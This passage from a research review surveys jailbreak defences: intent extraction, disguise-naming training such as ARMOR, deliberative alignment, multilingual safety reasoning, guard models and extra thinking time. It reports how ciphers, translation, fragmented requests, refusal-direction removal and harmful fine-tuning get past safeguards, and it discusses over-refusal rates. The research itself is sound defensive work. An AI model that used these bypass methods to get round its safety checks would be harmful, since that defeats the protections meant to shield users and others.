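Stating the intent first also delays the choice between refusing and complying. In ordinary Llama, the prompt alone makes "I cannot" a likely opening if it is harmful and "Here" if it is harmless. In the Intent-FT version, both kinds of prompt lead to similar openings, such as "First" or "The". The activations for harmful and harmless prompts are still separable, so the model still distinguishes them, but the distinction affects the reply later.

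Intent-FT makes the refusal direction harder to exploit. When Yeo and colleagues calculated the direction from an Intent-FT model and removed it, the model still mostly refused. Subtracting the direction at twice its normal size still produced many jailbreaks, but it also made the model less competent. Llama's accuracy on questions about hazardous chemistry fell from 47.0% to 41.3%. People who can download and alter a model can therefore still defeat the defence, though doing so makes the model's answers somewhat worse.

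Fine-tuning on harmful examples was also less effective against the Intent-FT models. After training on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, mixed with ten safe examples, Llama and Qwen gave answers with the highest harmfulness score to about 70% of the test requests. The Intent-FT versions gave none, although their ten safe examples included stated intents.

### Naming the disguise before judging the request

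Having a model state the user's intent can fail because the model mistakes the disguise for the actual request. Two defences from 2025 address this by having the model identify the disguise first.

In *Beyond Surface-Level Detection*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2025) broke 13 known jailbreaks down into 21 basic manipulations they call *meta-operations*, such as translation and replacing words. Their model first considers the prompt as a whole. If something looks odd, it examines the suspicious parts, names the manipulations, and infers whether the real aim differs from the apparent one. It then answers or refuses.

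The model first learns this from worked examples. A round of reinforcement learning then encourages it to look for manipulations that aren't on the list. Each attempt earns one point for a correct result and one for consistent reasoning, and the researchers rescale this score against other attempts at the same prompt to get $\tilde r$. The full reward is

$$R=\tilde r+\sum_j\min\left(\alpha H_j,\ \frac{|\tilde r|}{\kappa}\right)$$

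where the sum covers only newly named manipulations. $H_j$ measures how uncertain the model was over the words that name manipulation $j$, so the bonus favours less habitual guesses, and $\alpha$ sets its size. Because $\kappa$ is greater than 1, each bonus is smaller than the basic score. If $\tilde r$ is −1 and $\kappa$ is 2, for example, one invented manipulation can raise the reward to −0.5 at most, so a bad attempt remains a bad one.

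For Qwen2.5 7B, the success rates of four attacks outside the training list fell from 88–94% to 2–6%. The worked examples alone left them at 13–33%, and ordinary reinforcement learning without the bonus left them at 8–22%. One of the four is a real encoded request, because it rearranges the text so that the model has to restore it. Its success rate fell from 94.4% to 6.3%. None of the four attacks simply translated a request, though translation is on the training list.

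*ARMOR* (Zhao, Ma et al., 2025) gives the model a library of known disguises with definitions and examples. The model picks the disguise that fits best, uses it to infer the underlying request, and checks that request against a written safety policy. During training, the researchers randomly removed irrelevant entries from the library so that the model would learn to consult it rather than memorise it. They then had GPT-4o score each reasoning step and trained the model to prefer the steps that scored higher.

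Two attacks in which a program keeps improving the prompt succeeded against ARMOR 4% and 8% of the time, compared with 96% and 98% against Qwen2.5 7B, the model ARMOR was built from. They succeeded between 44% and 66% of the time against OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini. Each test used only 50 requests. ARMOR's defence also assumes that the attacker can't see or alter its reasoning.

Zhao and colleagues then removed parts of the method. The table gives the percentage of prompts the model complied with in two sets of jailbreaks.

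| Version | PAIR | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.6 | 78.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B with library and policy | 8.4 | 43.4 |
| ARMOR | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| ARMOR without the policy | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| ARMOR without the library | 2.0 | 8.4 |
| ARMOR without either | 2.8 | 26.3 |
| ARMOR trained without naming the disguise | 13.1 | 5.2 |

Removing the safety policy made almost no difference as long as the library was kept, so ARMOR seems to depend less on a written reminder than prompted Intention Analysis does. Naming the disguise matters more, because a model trained without that step was nearly as vulnerable to the PAIR prompts as the original Qwen. The WildJailbreak figures warrant some caution because the training data included other prompts from the same collection.

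ARMOR refused every harmful request whose intent it had extracted correctly. This could mean that extracting the intent causes the model to refuse, or that prompts that are easy to understand are also easy to refuse. The model remained fairly safe even when it got the intent wrong, which the researchers attribute to the policy check catching some errors.

Its results on unfamiliar disguises are more relevant to encoded and reconstruction requests. With no library, the attack that rearranges text succeeded 1.7% of the time, and an attack that hides the harmful request in references between parts of the prompt succeeded 13.1% of the time. With a library that described neither attack, the rates fell to zero and 1.0%, and adding descriptions of them brought both rates to zero. It is unclear why the library helped when it described neither attack. Perhaps the descriptions of other disguises helped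 the model recognize these by analogy, or perhaps a long list of jailbreak tricks made it more likely to treat any prompt as an attack.

*Reactivating Alignment* (2026) describes a method that scores the words in a prompt by how well they capture the user's request and passes on the high-scoring parts. The researchers compared this with random scoring, a kind of control the earlier studies mostly lacked. Random scoring often made jailbreaks look harmless, so accurate extraction matters for this method. But the attacks it handles put a template around a request without changing the request itself. If the request were written in cipher, the selected words would still be in cipher.

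*Safety Context Injection* (2026) instead adds a risk assessment to the prompt before the model answers. The rationale is that in long or multi-step attacks, the true intent may become apparent only after the model has committed to a harmful answer. An intent step at the start can't identify a request that the user hasn't finished making. *Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) tries to avoid special steps by training models on puzzles, wordplay and misleading premises unrelated to safety. The hope is that a model that learns to question a plausible first reading will do the same with a disguised request.

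### What an intent step costs

Intention Analysis roughly doubles the running time, because the model writes two replies. For Vicuna 7B, the average time per prompt rose from 10.2 to 17.3 seconds. A trained model writes only one reply, but a longer one. ARMOR-Think, a later version of ARMOR, cut the safety reasoning to a third of its length, but its average compliance rate on the safety benchmarks was 0.9%, compared with 0.2% for the original. Pu and colleagues report that running time increased by only 12% to 18%, but they compared the time per token, which leaves out the time spent on extra tokens.

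Stating the user's intent first usually has a small effect on ordinary ability. Zhang and colleagues found that with Intention Analysis, Vicuna 7B's win rate on a general helpfulness test fell from 66.2% to 62.8%, while Vicuna 13B's rose by two points. In Yeo and colleagues' tests, Intention Analysis lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 6.0 points for Llama and 3.8 for Qwen, while Intent-FT lowered it by 2.2 points for Llama and raised it by 1.9 for Qwen. ARMOR lost three points on the same kind of problem, but ARMOR-Think gained two over the original Qwen because it also learned to reason at length about harmless questions.

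Over-refusal varies more between methods. Intention Analysis made models refuse more harmless questions that contain alarming words, while Intent-FT made Llama and GPT-4.1 mini refuse fewer than before. When a user asked how to "smash" an exam, the Intent-FT model correctly identified the user's goal as doing well, whereas other defences led to a refusal or a guess about cheating. Working out the request has this advantage over a simple reminder. The meta-operations method also reduced refusals of harmless requests on a difficult test, from 11.9% to 6.9% for Llama and from 15.1% to 8.2% for Qwen. ARMOR increased refusals, answering 86.0% of harmless but alarming questions, compared with 96.8% for the original Qwen.

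These tests use harmless requests in plain English, so they can't detect the kind of blanket refusal that *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* found with encoded prompts. This gap is a particular problem for a method that lists translation as a manipulation, because most people who write in Zulu are not disguising anything. No study here measured how often a model trained to look for disguised requests refuses these users.

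## Does training a model to reason about safety rules help with translated and encoded requests?

A model that understands a request still has to decide whether to help. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, the safety training behind o1 and o3, teaches a model to check requests against written rules, much as ARMOR does. If it works as intended, translating or encoding a harmful request should be less effective, because the model applies the rules to what the request means rather than to how it is written.

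### How the training works

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful, with no safety data. The researchers give the model prompts sorted by safety category, each with the written rules for its category. The model writes a chain of thought about which rules apply, and then an answer. Another model, which also has the rules, scores these attempts, and the researchers discard the poor ones.

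Next they delete the rules from the prompts. If $s$ stands for the rules, $x$ for the user's prompt, $c$ for the chain of thought and $y$ for the answer, the model generated its examples from one input and now trains on another:

$$(c,y)\sim G(\cdot\mid s,x)\quad\text{then maximise}\quad\log\pi(c,y\mid x)$$

$G$ is the helpful model and $\pi$ is the model being trained. The prompt no longer includes $s$, so $\pi$ must learn what the rules contain to reproduce a chain of thought that refers to them. Fine-tuning on these examples therefore teaches $\pi$ both the rules and a way of reasoning about them.

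In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers more prompts and a judge that has the rules scores the answers. In the accompanying paper, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) tested the method with parts removed. They report that fine-tuning gives the model a strong tendency to reason about safety and that reinforcement learning refines it. Nobody wrote any of the chains of thought or answers by hand.

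*Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, sums up deliberative alignment as Constitutional AI plus chain of thought. Both methods begin with written principles, but Constitutional AI uses them only to help produce the training labels. The model being trained never sees the principles, so it has to infer the rules from examples of good and bad answers.

A model that learns from refusals of plain English requests could pick up on their typical wording, which a translation or a cipher removes. Similarly, a new librarian who learns what people may borrow from past loans and refusals might notice that most of the refused books were heavy encyclopedias, conclude that people can't borrow heavy books, and lend out a slim reference guide. A librarian who had read the rule "reference books stay in the library" would know not to lend the guide.

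OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on StrongREJECT, which tests resistance to jailbreaks, and XSTest, which tests whether models answer harmless questions that look harmful. o1 improved on both, which is hard because safety training often improves results on one kind of test while worsening them on the other. This is good evidence about o1 but weaker evidence about the training method, because o1 differs from the other three models in much more than how it learned its safety rules.

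### OpenAI's example of an encoded request

OpenAI published one of o1's chains of thought for a request written in a simple, well-known letter code. The user asked for a reply in plain text that didn't reveal the decoded message. The model decoded the message letter by letter and found a question about how to take payments for a pornographic website that the police couldn't trace.

It then notes that running such a site might be legal, but because the user wants to avoid detection by the police, it classifies this under the rules as a request for help with breaking the law. It also concludes that the user encoded the request "presumably to get me to bypass the policy". It refuses in a single sentence.

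Of these steps, only the decoding recovers the underlying request. The model knew the user's purpose, to hide from the police, because the user had stated it in the message. Without that sentence, the decoded text would have been a question about payment methods, which the owner of a legal business might ask for their own or their customers' privacy. The model would then have had much less information to use when reasoning about the rules.

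The conclusion about the code is also a guess about the user's purpose. Some people write in code because they enjoy puzzles or want to see whether a chatbot can read it. The guess made little difference here, since the decoded request already broke the rules, but a model that gave it more weight would be inclined to refuse the encoded question about boiling an egg.

The example clearly illustrates what OpenAI hopes will happen. But OpenAI selected the example, and it uses an easy code, so we can't infer a success rate from it.

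### Does the reasoning carry over to new disguises?

The most informative test would be to train a model to reason about the rules using only plain English requests, then send it requests in other languages and in codes. Success would mean that the reasoning had generalized and that the developer didn't have to anticipate every language and code. OpenAI reports that deliberative alignment "enables strong generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios", meaning situations unlike those in the training data. The announcement gives no figures for this and doesn't name the scenarios. The claim is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well the method works on, say, a Zulu request when the model's safety training covered only English ones.

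*On Deliberative Alignment*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI tested jailbreaks designed for models without this training. Attackers will probably look for new prompts that mislead the chain of thought. But the commentary predicts that most existing jailbreaks will fail against a model that works out what the user is asking for and then checks that against its policy.

### What a model learns from refusals alone

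In *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested whether refusal examples teach a model the wrong lesson. They fine-tuned the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, which had not yet had any safety training, on 5,000 harmful requests with brief refusals and 30,000 ordinary requests with helpful answers. The models learned to refuse plainly worded harmful requests almost every time, but usually failed to refuse disguised ones.

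Wang and colleagues tested whether models that failed to refuse lacked the knowledge they needed or had it and didn't use it. They sampled many answers to the same prompt and counted an attack as unsuccessful if at least one answer was safe. For one attack on the 8B model, the success rate fell from 58.0% with a single answer to 16.5% with 64. They conclude that the model had enough safety knowledge but that refusal training hadn't taught it to use that knowledge reliably.

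This is a generous way of measuring knowledge. If each answer has a probability $p$ of being safe, the probability that at least one of $n$ independent answers is safe is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at only 3% and $n$ at 64, this comes to 86%. A model that complied 97% of the time would therefore seem able to identify most of the requests as harmful. Some of the "safe" samples might also be useless replies rather than refusals. The sampling experiment therefore shows that the models could produce a safe answer, but not that they could recognize when one was needed.

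Their other evidence comes from inside the models. Wang and colleagues borrow a standard way of thinking about models that face unfamiliar data:

$$\epsilon_{\text{test}}\lesssim\epsilon_{\text{train}}+d(p_{\text{train}},p_{\text{test}})+\lambda$$

The error on new prompts depends on the error on familiar ones, the distance $d$ between the two kinds of prompt in the model's internal representations, and a remainder $\lambda$ that training can't remove. In a plot of the models' activations, plainly worded harmful requests were clearly separate from ordinary requests, but disguised requests lay among the ordinary ones. This fits the idea that the models had learned a shortcut based on surface features, though the plot can't establish which features they used. The overlap also resembles the one other researchers found between harmful and harmless prompts in languages other than English.

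Their alternative resembles the first half of deliberative alignment. GPT-4o receives each harmful request with a set of guidelines, writes out its reasoning, gives each step a safety score between 0 and 1, and then refuses. Other models filter out examples in which GPT-4o ignores the guidelines or fails to refuse. The researchers then remove the guidelines from the remaining examples and fine-tune on them. In the main experiments, the guidelines describe how to think (for example, by considering several angles) more than what to allow, and the researchers don't use reinforcement learning.

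The table shows attack success rates in per cent. "Refusals" and "reasoning" are the two kinds of training.

| Attack | 8B, refusals | 8B, reasoning | 70B, refusals | 70B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Role play | 45.5 | 4.0 | 70.0 | 4.0 |
| SelfCipher | 58.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 | 0.0 |
| Rewording | 50.0 | 17.0 | 40.0 | 19.0 |
| Persuasion | 92.0 | 44.0 | 72.0 | 38.0 |

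Despite its name, SelfCipher is the plain-language variant of CipherChat and involves no cipher. The zeros in the SelfCipher row are therefore results for role play and sample unsafe answers. The experiment doesn't test whether a model that has learned to reason will decode a request and then refuse it.

The refusal-trained models are also a weak baseline. Wang and colleagues ran the same attack on Meta's own chat version of Llama 3 8B, and it never succeeded, even before they added reasoning training, so Meta's ordinary safety training had evidently already dealt with it. Adding reasoning training to that model cut the success rate of rewording attacks from 21% to 6%, but that of persuasion attacks only from 32% to 26%. Two existing methods that train the model's internal representations directly, without reasoning, cut rewording to 2% and persuasion to 4% or less. Combining reasoning training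 with one of these methods worked better than either alone.

The case that reasoning is *necessary* for generalization is weak. There is a better case that training models to reason helps them apply new rules that developers add to the prompt. When another language model repeatedly rewrote requests, it succeeded 68% of the time against the 8B reasoning-trained model and 58% against the 70B. Most of the successful prompts invented roles or scenes, so the researchers put a guideline about this in front of each prompt, and the rates fell to 14% and 4%. With the same guideline, the rate for the refusal-trained models stayed at 96% for the 8B and fell only from 94% to 84% for the 70B. The researchers wrote the guideline with this attack in mind, which makes the final figures look better than they should, but only the reasoning-trained models benefited much from it.

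Adding guidelines to the training data, including one about recognising the user's intent, also helped. For the 8B model, the success rate of persuasion attacks fell from 44% to 30%, and that of rewording attacks from 17% to 12%. The guidelines also covered other matters, such as cultural sensitivity, so it is unclear how much the one about intent contributed. Over-refusal rose slightly, with the reasoning version of Meta's model answering 92% of the harmless questions in XSTest, compared with 95% for the original.

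One result suggests that reasoning before answering is not enough on its own. In a smaller experiment, a model trained to reason step by step, without safety scores, was almost as vulnerable to role play as one trained on refusals (30.0% and 31.5%). Having it assess its own reasoning reduced the rate to 11.0%, and training it to base its final answer explicitly on the lowest score reduced it to 4.5%. Without that last step, a model could write a harmful passage, give it a safety score of zero, and then include it in the answer.

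### Unsafe behaviour that survives the training

OpenAI's method trains a reasoning model on its own best attempts. People who work with small open models often train them on reasoning written by a stronger model instead. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) tested this with seven teacher models and six students of up to 14 billion parameters. A bigger or safer teacher didn't reliably produce a safer student. The students learned to write reasoning like their teachers', but still gave some harmful answers after reasoning that way.

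The students were also inconsistent. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt. For a significant fraction of the prompts where a single answer had been harmful, more than half of the eight were safe. This is a much stricter standard than one safe answer in 64, so it is better evidence that the students often could refuse and sometimes didn't.

To find out where the harmful answers came from, the researchers compared each student with the model it had been before the safety training. For each answer, they calculated how differently the two versions would have predicted its words:

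$$\bar D=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}D_{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot\mid t_{<l})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid t_{<l})\big)$$

$L$ is the length of the prompt and answer together, $t_{<l}$ is the text before position $l$, and $D_{KL}$ is zero when the two versions give every possible next token the same probability. The average divergence was lower for harmful answers than for safe ones, and the two versions' activations were also more similar. Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the harmful answers come from the base model's tendencies, which remain despite the new reasoning.

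That may be right, but the measurement would probably come out this way anyway. The training examples for harmful requests show safety reasoning followed by a refusal, so we'd expect the student to differ most from the base model when it refuses and to resemble it more when it complies. The comparison does offer a practical way to choose between answers. By sampling eight and keeping the one whose activations least resembled the base model's, the researchers reduced attack success rates on three sets of harmful prompts by 28.2%, 31.3% and 35.4% relative to the original rates. The gains persisted after reinforcement learning. Choosing the answer the model was most certain of made the results worse. The researchers describe the loss of general ability as minimal, although scores fell by 7.6% on school mathematics and 11.4% on general knowledge.

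At least for small models, learning to produce the right kind of chain of thought doesn't guarantee the right answer. It's unclear how much of this applies to a model like o1, which is far more capable than these student models and learned from its own reasoning.

Training a model on only a reasoning model's answers can make it less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on refusals written by OpenAI's o1-mini. All three became easier to jailbreak on MultiJail, by up to 16.6 percentage points. The training data didn't include o1-mini's reasoning, so the result is consistent with the view that refusals alone don't teach safety well, but the study didn't train a version with the reasoning for comparison.

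### Which language should the reasoning be in?

If somebody asks a reasoning model a question in Thai, it will often reason in English and then answer in Thai. This could improve safety, since most of the model's safety training was in English. But the model could also make mistakes when it translates the request into English or turns its conclusion into a Thai answer.

On tasks that have nothing to do with safety, models generally reason better in English than in the language of the question, according to *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025). But it also found that they sometimes make mistakes in translating the question that they'd probably have avoided by staying in the original language. For a harmful request, such a mistake could remove the detail that makes it harmful. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that even the most advanced models tested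 often reverted to English. Prompting the models to think in the user's language made the reasoning easier for that user to check but lowered accuracy. Training on 100 examples made the models' reasoning match the user's language more often, but some accuracy was still lost. In *MET* (2026), which deals with moral reasoning, forcing a small Qwen model to think in the user's language without training it to do so lowered its score by 2.17 points on average.

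Safety doesn't necessarily improve with accuracy. *Language Matters* (2025) found that steering models' reasoning towards English made their output more toxic for every language tested except Russian, where it made the output less toxic.

These studies change the language in which a finished model reasons. A developer can also change the language of the safety reasoning used in training. Al Sahili (2026) tried this in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"*, a five-week project for BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses. Al Sahili took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already reasons in the user's language and fine-tuned three versions of it on STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 safety examples with reasoning based on written policies. One version used the English originals, one used translated prompts with English reasoning, and one used translations of both. The table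 gives the average percentage of safe replies on two tests in English, Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi.

| Training | StrongREJECT | JBB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | 57.0 |
| English only | 66.0 | 75.4 |
| Translated prompts, English reasoning | 80.5 | 83.2 |
| Translated prompts and reasoning | 82.6 | 84.2 |

Nearly all of the improvement over English-only training came from translating the prompts, although Al Sahili emphasises the benefit of translating the chain of thought. Translating the reasoning too added only 2.1 points on one test and 1.0 on the other, which could easily be noise in a single experiment scored by an automatic judge. The multilingual versions may also have had more training examples. Still, safety reasoning learned only from English prompts didn't fully carry over to the other languages, even in a model that already reasoned in them.

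The version with everything translated often did better than the English-only one on English prompts too, which surprised Al Sahili. Al Sahili tentatively suggests that training on the same argument in several languages makes the model less likely to memorise English phrases.

### When the answer ignores the reasoning

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ACTR*, tested more directly whether poor reasoning makes models less safe outside English. They used Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 12B, which tend to reason in English whatever the language of the request. For each harmful request, they replaced the model's reasoning about the translated version with its reasoning about the English version, then let the model write its answer. If poor reasoning were the cause, this should have made the answers about as safe as the English ones.

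It made almost no difference. Averaged over six languages, the attack success rate on MultiJail fell from 16.09% to 16.03% for Qwen and from 8.41% to 7.99% for Gemma. The table shows Qwen's results. The last column gives the share of requests where a judge rated the model's original reasoning safe but its answer unsafe.

| Language of request | Own reasoning | Reasoning from English version | Safe reasoning, unsafe answer |
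|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.75% | – | 0.24% |
| Chinese | 9.21% | 10.48% | 2.54% |
| Thai | 13.33% | 11.43% | 2.86% |
| Korean | 14.92% | 15.24% | 3.81% |
| Afrikaans | 15.56% | 14.92% | 4.76% |
| Bengali | 15.87% | 16.19% | 5.71% |
| Nepali | 27.62% | 27.94% | 6.67% |

The most striking case is Nepali. The same reasoning, written for the English requests, led to harmful answers 11.75% of the time when the model answered in English and 27.94% of the time when it answered in Nepali. So for at least 16% of the requests, reasoning that led to a safe answer in English led to a harmful one in Nepali. A model can apparently understand a request and recognise the danger in English, but still give a harmful answer in another language.

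This doesn't account for all of Qwen's failures. In English, nearly every harmful answer followed reasoning that was already unsafe. On average, the other six languages were 4.3 percentage points less safe than English, and their rate of safe reasoning followed by an unsafe answer was 4.2 points higher. That increase is about the right size to explain the average safety gap, but not the much larger gap in Nepali.

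Why would an answer ignore the reasoning before it? As a model writes each word, its attention layers combine information from the earlier text. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much of this came from the reasoning, using the ratio

$$\frac{\lVert o_{\text{reasoning}}\rVert^2}{\lVert o_{\text{all}}\rVert^2}$$

where $o_{\text{all}}$ is an attention layer's output and $o_{\text{reasoning}}$ is the part that comes from the chain of thought. The ratio was lower in the other languages than in English, and languages where it was much lower generally had higher attack success rates. They also looked for units in the attention layers that influenced the answer strongly when the model reasoned first, but less when it didn't. Switching these off raised the attack success rate on MultiJail from 15.46% to 31.07% for Qwen and from 7.89% to 51.79% for Gemma. Switching off the same number of random units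 raised it by less than two points. That is decent causal evidence that these units matter for safety, and it fits the idea that they help the answer to draw on the reasoning.

The repair retrains only those units. For each harmful prompt, the model writes several chains of thought and answers, and a judge rewards it whenever the answer agrees with the reasoning, whether or not either is safe. Qwen's attack success rate on MultiJail fell to 0.63% in English and 4.13% in Bengali. In Swahili, which wasn't among the training languages, it fell from 62.86% to 1.27%. Gemma improved less in new languages. Its rate in Javanese, for example, fell only from 10.79% to 8.57%.

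Better agreement can't fully explain this. In English there was hardly any disagreement to remove, yet the attack success rate still fell by 11 points, so the training must have made the reasoning itself safer. The training prompts were all harmful, and the easiest way to be consistent may be to object to the prompt in the reasoning and then refuse. A control experiment supports this. Retraining random units with the same reward gave nearly the same attack success rates, but it led Qwen to refuse 52.0% of the harmless questions in XSTest. With the selected units, Qwen refused 6.4%, compared with 4.4% before any retraining. Those questions are in English, so the refusal rate could be higher in Swahili, where harmful answers fell the most.

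### Guard models that reason

A *guard model* is a separate model that labels each request safe or unsafe, so the service can block unsafe ones before the assistant replies. It doesn't have to write an answer in Nepali, which removes one step where the safety judgment can get lost, but it still has to understand the request. *SingGuard* (2026), which introduces such a model, notes that guards often fail by letting through unsafe prompts that aren't in English.

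*CultureGuard* (2025) includes a test of whether reasoning helps with translated requests. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3 can label a request immediately or reason about it first, so both settings use the same model and training. The table shows the percentage of MultiJail's harmful requests flagged in each setting, along with the results for Llama Guard 3, which doesn't reason.

| Guard model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Thai |
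|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian, reasoning off | 95.73 | 85.40 | 67.30 | 39.37 |
| Granite Guardian, reasoning on | 95.37 | 85.08 | 73.02 | 56.19 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 68.68 | 60.95 | 62.54 | 66.03 |

Reasoning helped Granite Guardian most in Thai, where it had been weakest, and made no real difference in English or Chinese. We'd expect this if reasoning helps the model work out requests it didn't understand at first. But even with reasoning, Granite Guardian missed 44% of the harmful Thai requests, and Llama Guard caught more of them without reasoning. What Llama Guard learned about Thai in training apparently helped it more than reasoning helped Granite Guardian.

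A guard model can also learn to reason in more than one language. In *MrGuard*, Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini explain why each training prompt was safe or unsafe, in English and, for translated prompts, also in the prompt's language. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on these explanations, then used reinforcement learning on prompts that grew steadily harder, with local slang and references to local places and food. On the harder prompts, the model received extra reward for reasoning in the prompt's language.

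The table compares it with three other guards on languages that MrGuard hadn't trained on. The scores are F1 scores, as percentages.

| Guard model | Reasons? | RTP-LX | MultiJail |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | No | 34.28 | 50.77 |
| Llama Guard 3 | No | 45.91 | 75.25 |
| GuardReasoner | Yes | 61.35 | 78.29 |
| MrGuard | Yes | 86.90 | 96.15 |

GuardReasoner was trained on 127,000 English examples, and MrGuard on 30,000 English and 6,000 multilingual ones. Both are reasoning models based on Llama 3.1 8B, so the large gap in their performance probably comes from MrGuard's multilingual examples and later reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues also tested MrGuard on prompts that mixed several languages and on harmful requests surrounded by harmless text in low-resource languages, and report that its judgments remained accurate.

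The MultiJail scores need some care. All of MultiJail's requests are harmful, so a guard can't raise a false alarm, and the F1 score depends only on the share $R$ of requests that it flags:

$$F_1=\frac{2R}{1+R}$$

MrGuard's score of 96.15 means it flagged roughly 93% of the requests. A guard that flagged every message in Swahili, including harmless ones, would score 100.

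## Does more thinking time give more protection?

A developer can also let a reasoning model think for longer without changing its training. Many models have a setting, usually called *reasoning effort*, that controls the length of the chain of thought. If ciphers and puzzles work partly because the model starts to answer before it has worked out the request, extra time ought to help.

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They varied how long the models thought and how hard the attacker tried, and measured how often the attack succeeded at each combination. They didn't train the models against the attacks or tell them what kind of attack to expect.

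### Clear rules and loopholes

Many of the tasks had one right answer. In the simplest tasks, the prompt contained a mathematics problem, a marked-off block of text and an instruction to ignore the block. The attacker wrote the block and tried to make the model answer 42, add one to the right answer, or multiply it by seven. One attack filled the block with worked examples of the wrong behaviour, so the block's length was the measure of the attacker's effort. In another, a language model wrote the block and tried again using its failed attempts, up to 25 times.

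Attacks with longer blocks of examples succeeded more often, but at any given length, the success rate fell towards zero as the models thought for longer. The same happened in most settings when the model had to look up a fact on a web page where the attacker had planted instructions.

Harmful requests gave a different result. The attacking model received a harmful request and could use any wording that might draw out relevant information. It succeeded within a few attempts, however long the defending model thought. It usually tried early on to remove any sign of harmful intent. In a published example, it turned a request about hiding a dangerous plan into a general question about privacy tools.

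The automatic judge compared each reply with the original harmful request, so a reasonable answer to a reasonable question could count as a successful attack. Zaremba and colleagues therefore attribute these successes to a mismatch between the judge and the model's policies. That seems fair to the model, which had no clear rule for the question it received. But the attacker still got something useful, and no amount of thinking could recover an intention that the attacker had removed from the text.

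More thinking time helped against familiar jailbreaks. The researchers applied 35 of them to 60 harmful requests and scored the models on the worst tenth of the replies to each request, which approximates an attacker who knows roughly which jailbreaks work best. The scores improved almost steadily with thinking time. Because the scores combine all 35 jailbreaks, they can't show whether any one type, such as translation, became less effective.

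Forty people also attacked o1-preview at five levels of thinking, without knowing which level they faced. They kept going until they had 20 successful prompts for each level, and the researchers then tried those prompts at the other levels.

| Thinking level | Success of prompts found at other levels | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 36% | 11.0 |
| Second | 30% | 16.8 |
| Third | 21% | 15.6 |
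| Fourth | 20% | 15.9 |
| Highest | 19% | 22.6 |

About 9% of attempts succeeded at the lowest level of thinking time and 4% at the highest. With only 20 successes per level, the differences between neighbouring levels may be due to chance, but the overall trend is probably real. It is also modest, since an attacker who kept trying needed only about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest.

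### Why a little thinking can help the attacker

Attack success sometimes rose before it fell. When the attacker wanted the model to give the right answer multiplied by seven, the attack failed at the lowest levels of thinking. Its success rate rose as thinking increased, then declined towards zero. The researchers believe that a model with almost no time to think couldn't follow the attacker's pattern, because it had to solve the problem and then do another multiplication.

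Similarly, GPT-3.5 was safe from difficult ciphers because it couldn't read them. Encoded requests might produce the same rise and fall in attack success within a single model as its thinking time increases. With no time to think, the model would write nonsense. With a little time, it would decode the request and answer it, and with more, it would also recognize the request as harmful and refuse. Zaremba and colleagues didn't report such a test, but this possibility is a reason to check several effort settings before concluding that more thinking makes a model less safe, or that a model is safe at its lowest setting.

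Longer thinking also isn't better in every case. At all but the lowest effort setting, attacks succeeded more often on average when the chain of thought was among the longest 5% than when it was of median length. The researchers call this "nerd sniping" and suggest that the model gets stuck in unproductive loops. Some prompts may also simply be confusing, which would lead to both long reasoning and mistakes. Attackers can also try to shorten the reasoning. A prompt designed to do this made o1-mini considerably easier to attack but had less effect on o1-preview. Service operators could at least watch for suspiciously short reasoning.

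### What extra thinking can supply

Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions that a model must meet to respond safely under attack. The table applies these conditions to a harmful request in Zulu and to one in cipher, neither of which their paper discusses.

| Condition | Request in Zulu | Request in cipher |
|---|---|---|
| The model can separate the parts of its input, such as instructions and data | Usually easy, since the whole message is a request | The model must treat the decoded text as a request and not only as the solution to a puzzle |
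| Rules exist that say what is allowed | The same rules apply as in English | The same rules apply as in plain text |
| The model knows the rules | It probably learned them mainly from English examples | It probably learned them mainly from plain text |
| The model can apply the rules to this case | It must understand the Zulu and see which rule applies | It must decode the message and see which rule applies |

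Extra thinking helps meet only the last condition. The researchers compare the model to a judge, who may rule better with more time but can't fix a badly written law. Deliberative alignment mainly helps meet the third condition, because it trains the model on reasoning that refers to the rules.

On this account, extra thinking should help with encoded requests, because the model can write out and check each decoding step. It should help less with translated requests, because a model that reads Zulu well understands the question quickly, and thinking longer can't supply the meaning of a word the model never learned. The model might still guess the meaning from context, or restate the request in English and notice a danger it had missed.

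### More effort on requests in pieces

The most direct evidence comes from tests in which the model must piece together a harmful request. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) split 100 harmful requests from AdvBench into fragments, none of which stated the whole request. The prompt ended with a neutral instruction to put the information together. Some versions scattered the fragments through thousands of tokens of text from books.

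The table shows the percentage of safe replies from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, at three levels of reasoning effort. Each figure is an average over three ways of splitting the requests.

| Surrounding text | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 91% | 92% |
| 64,000 tokens | 12% | 40% | 63% |

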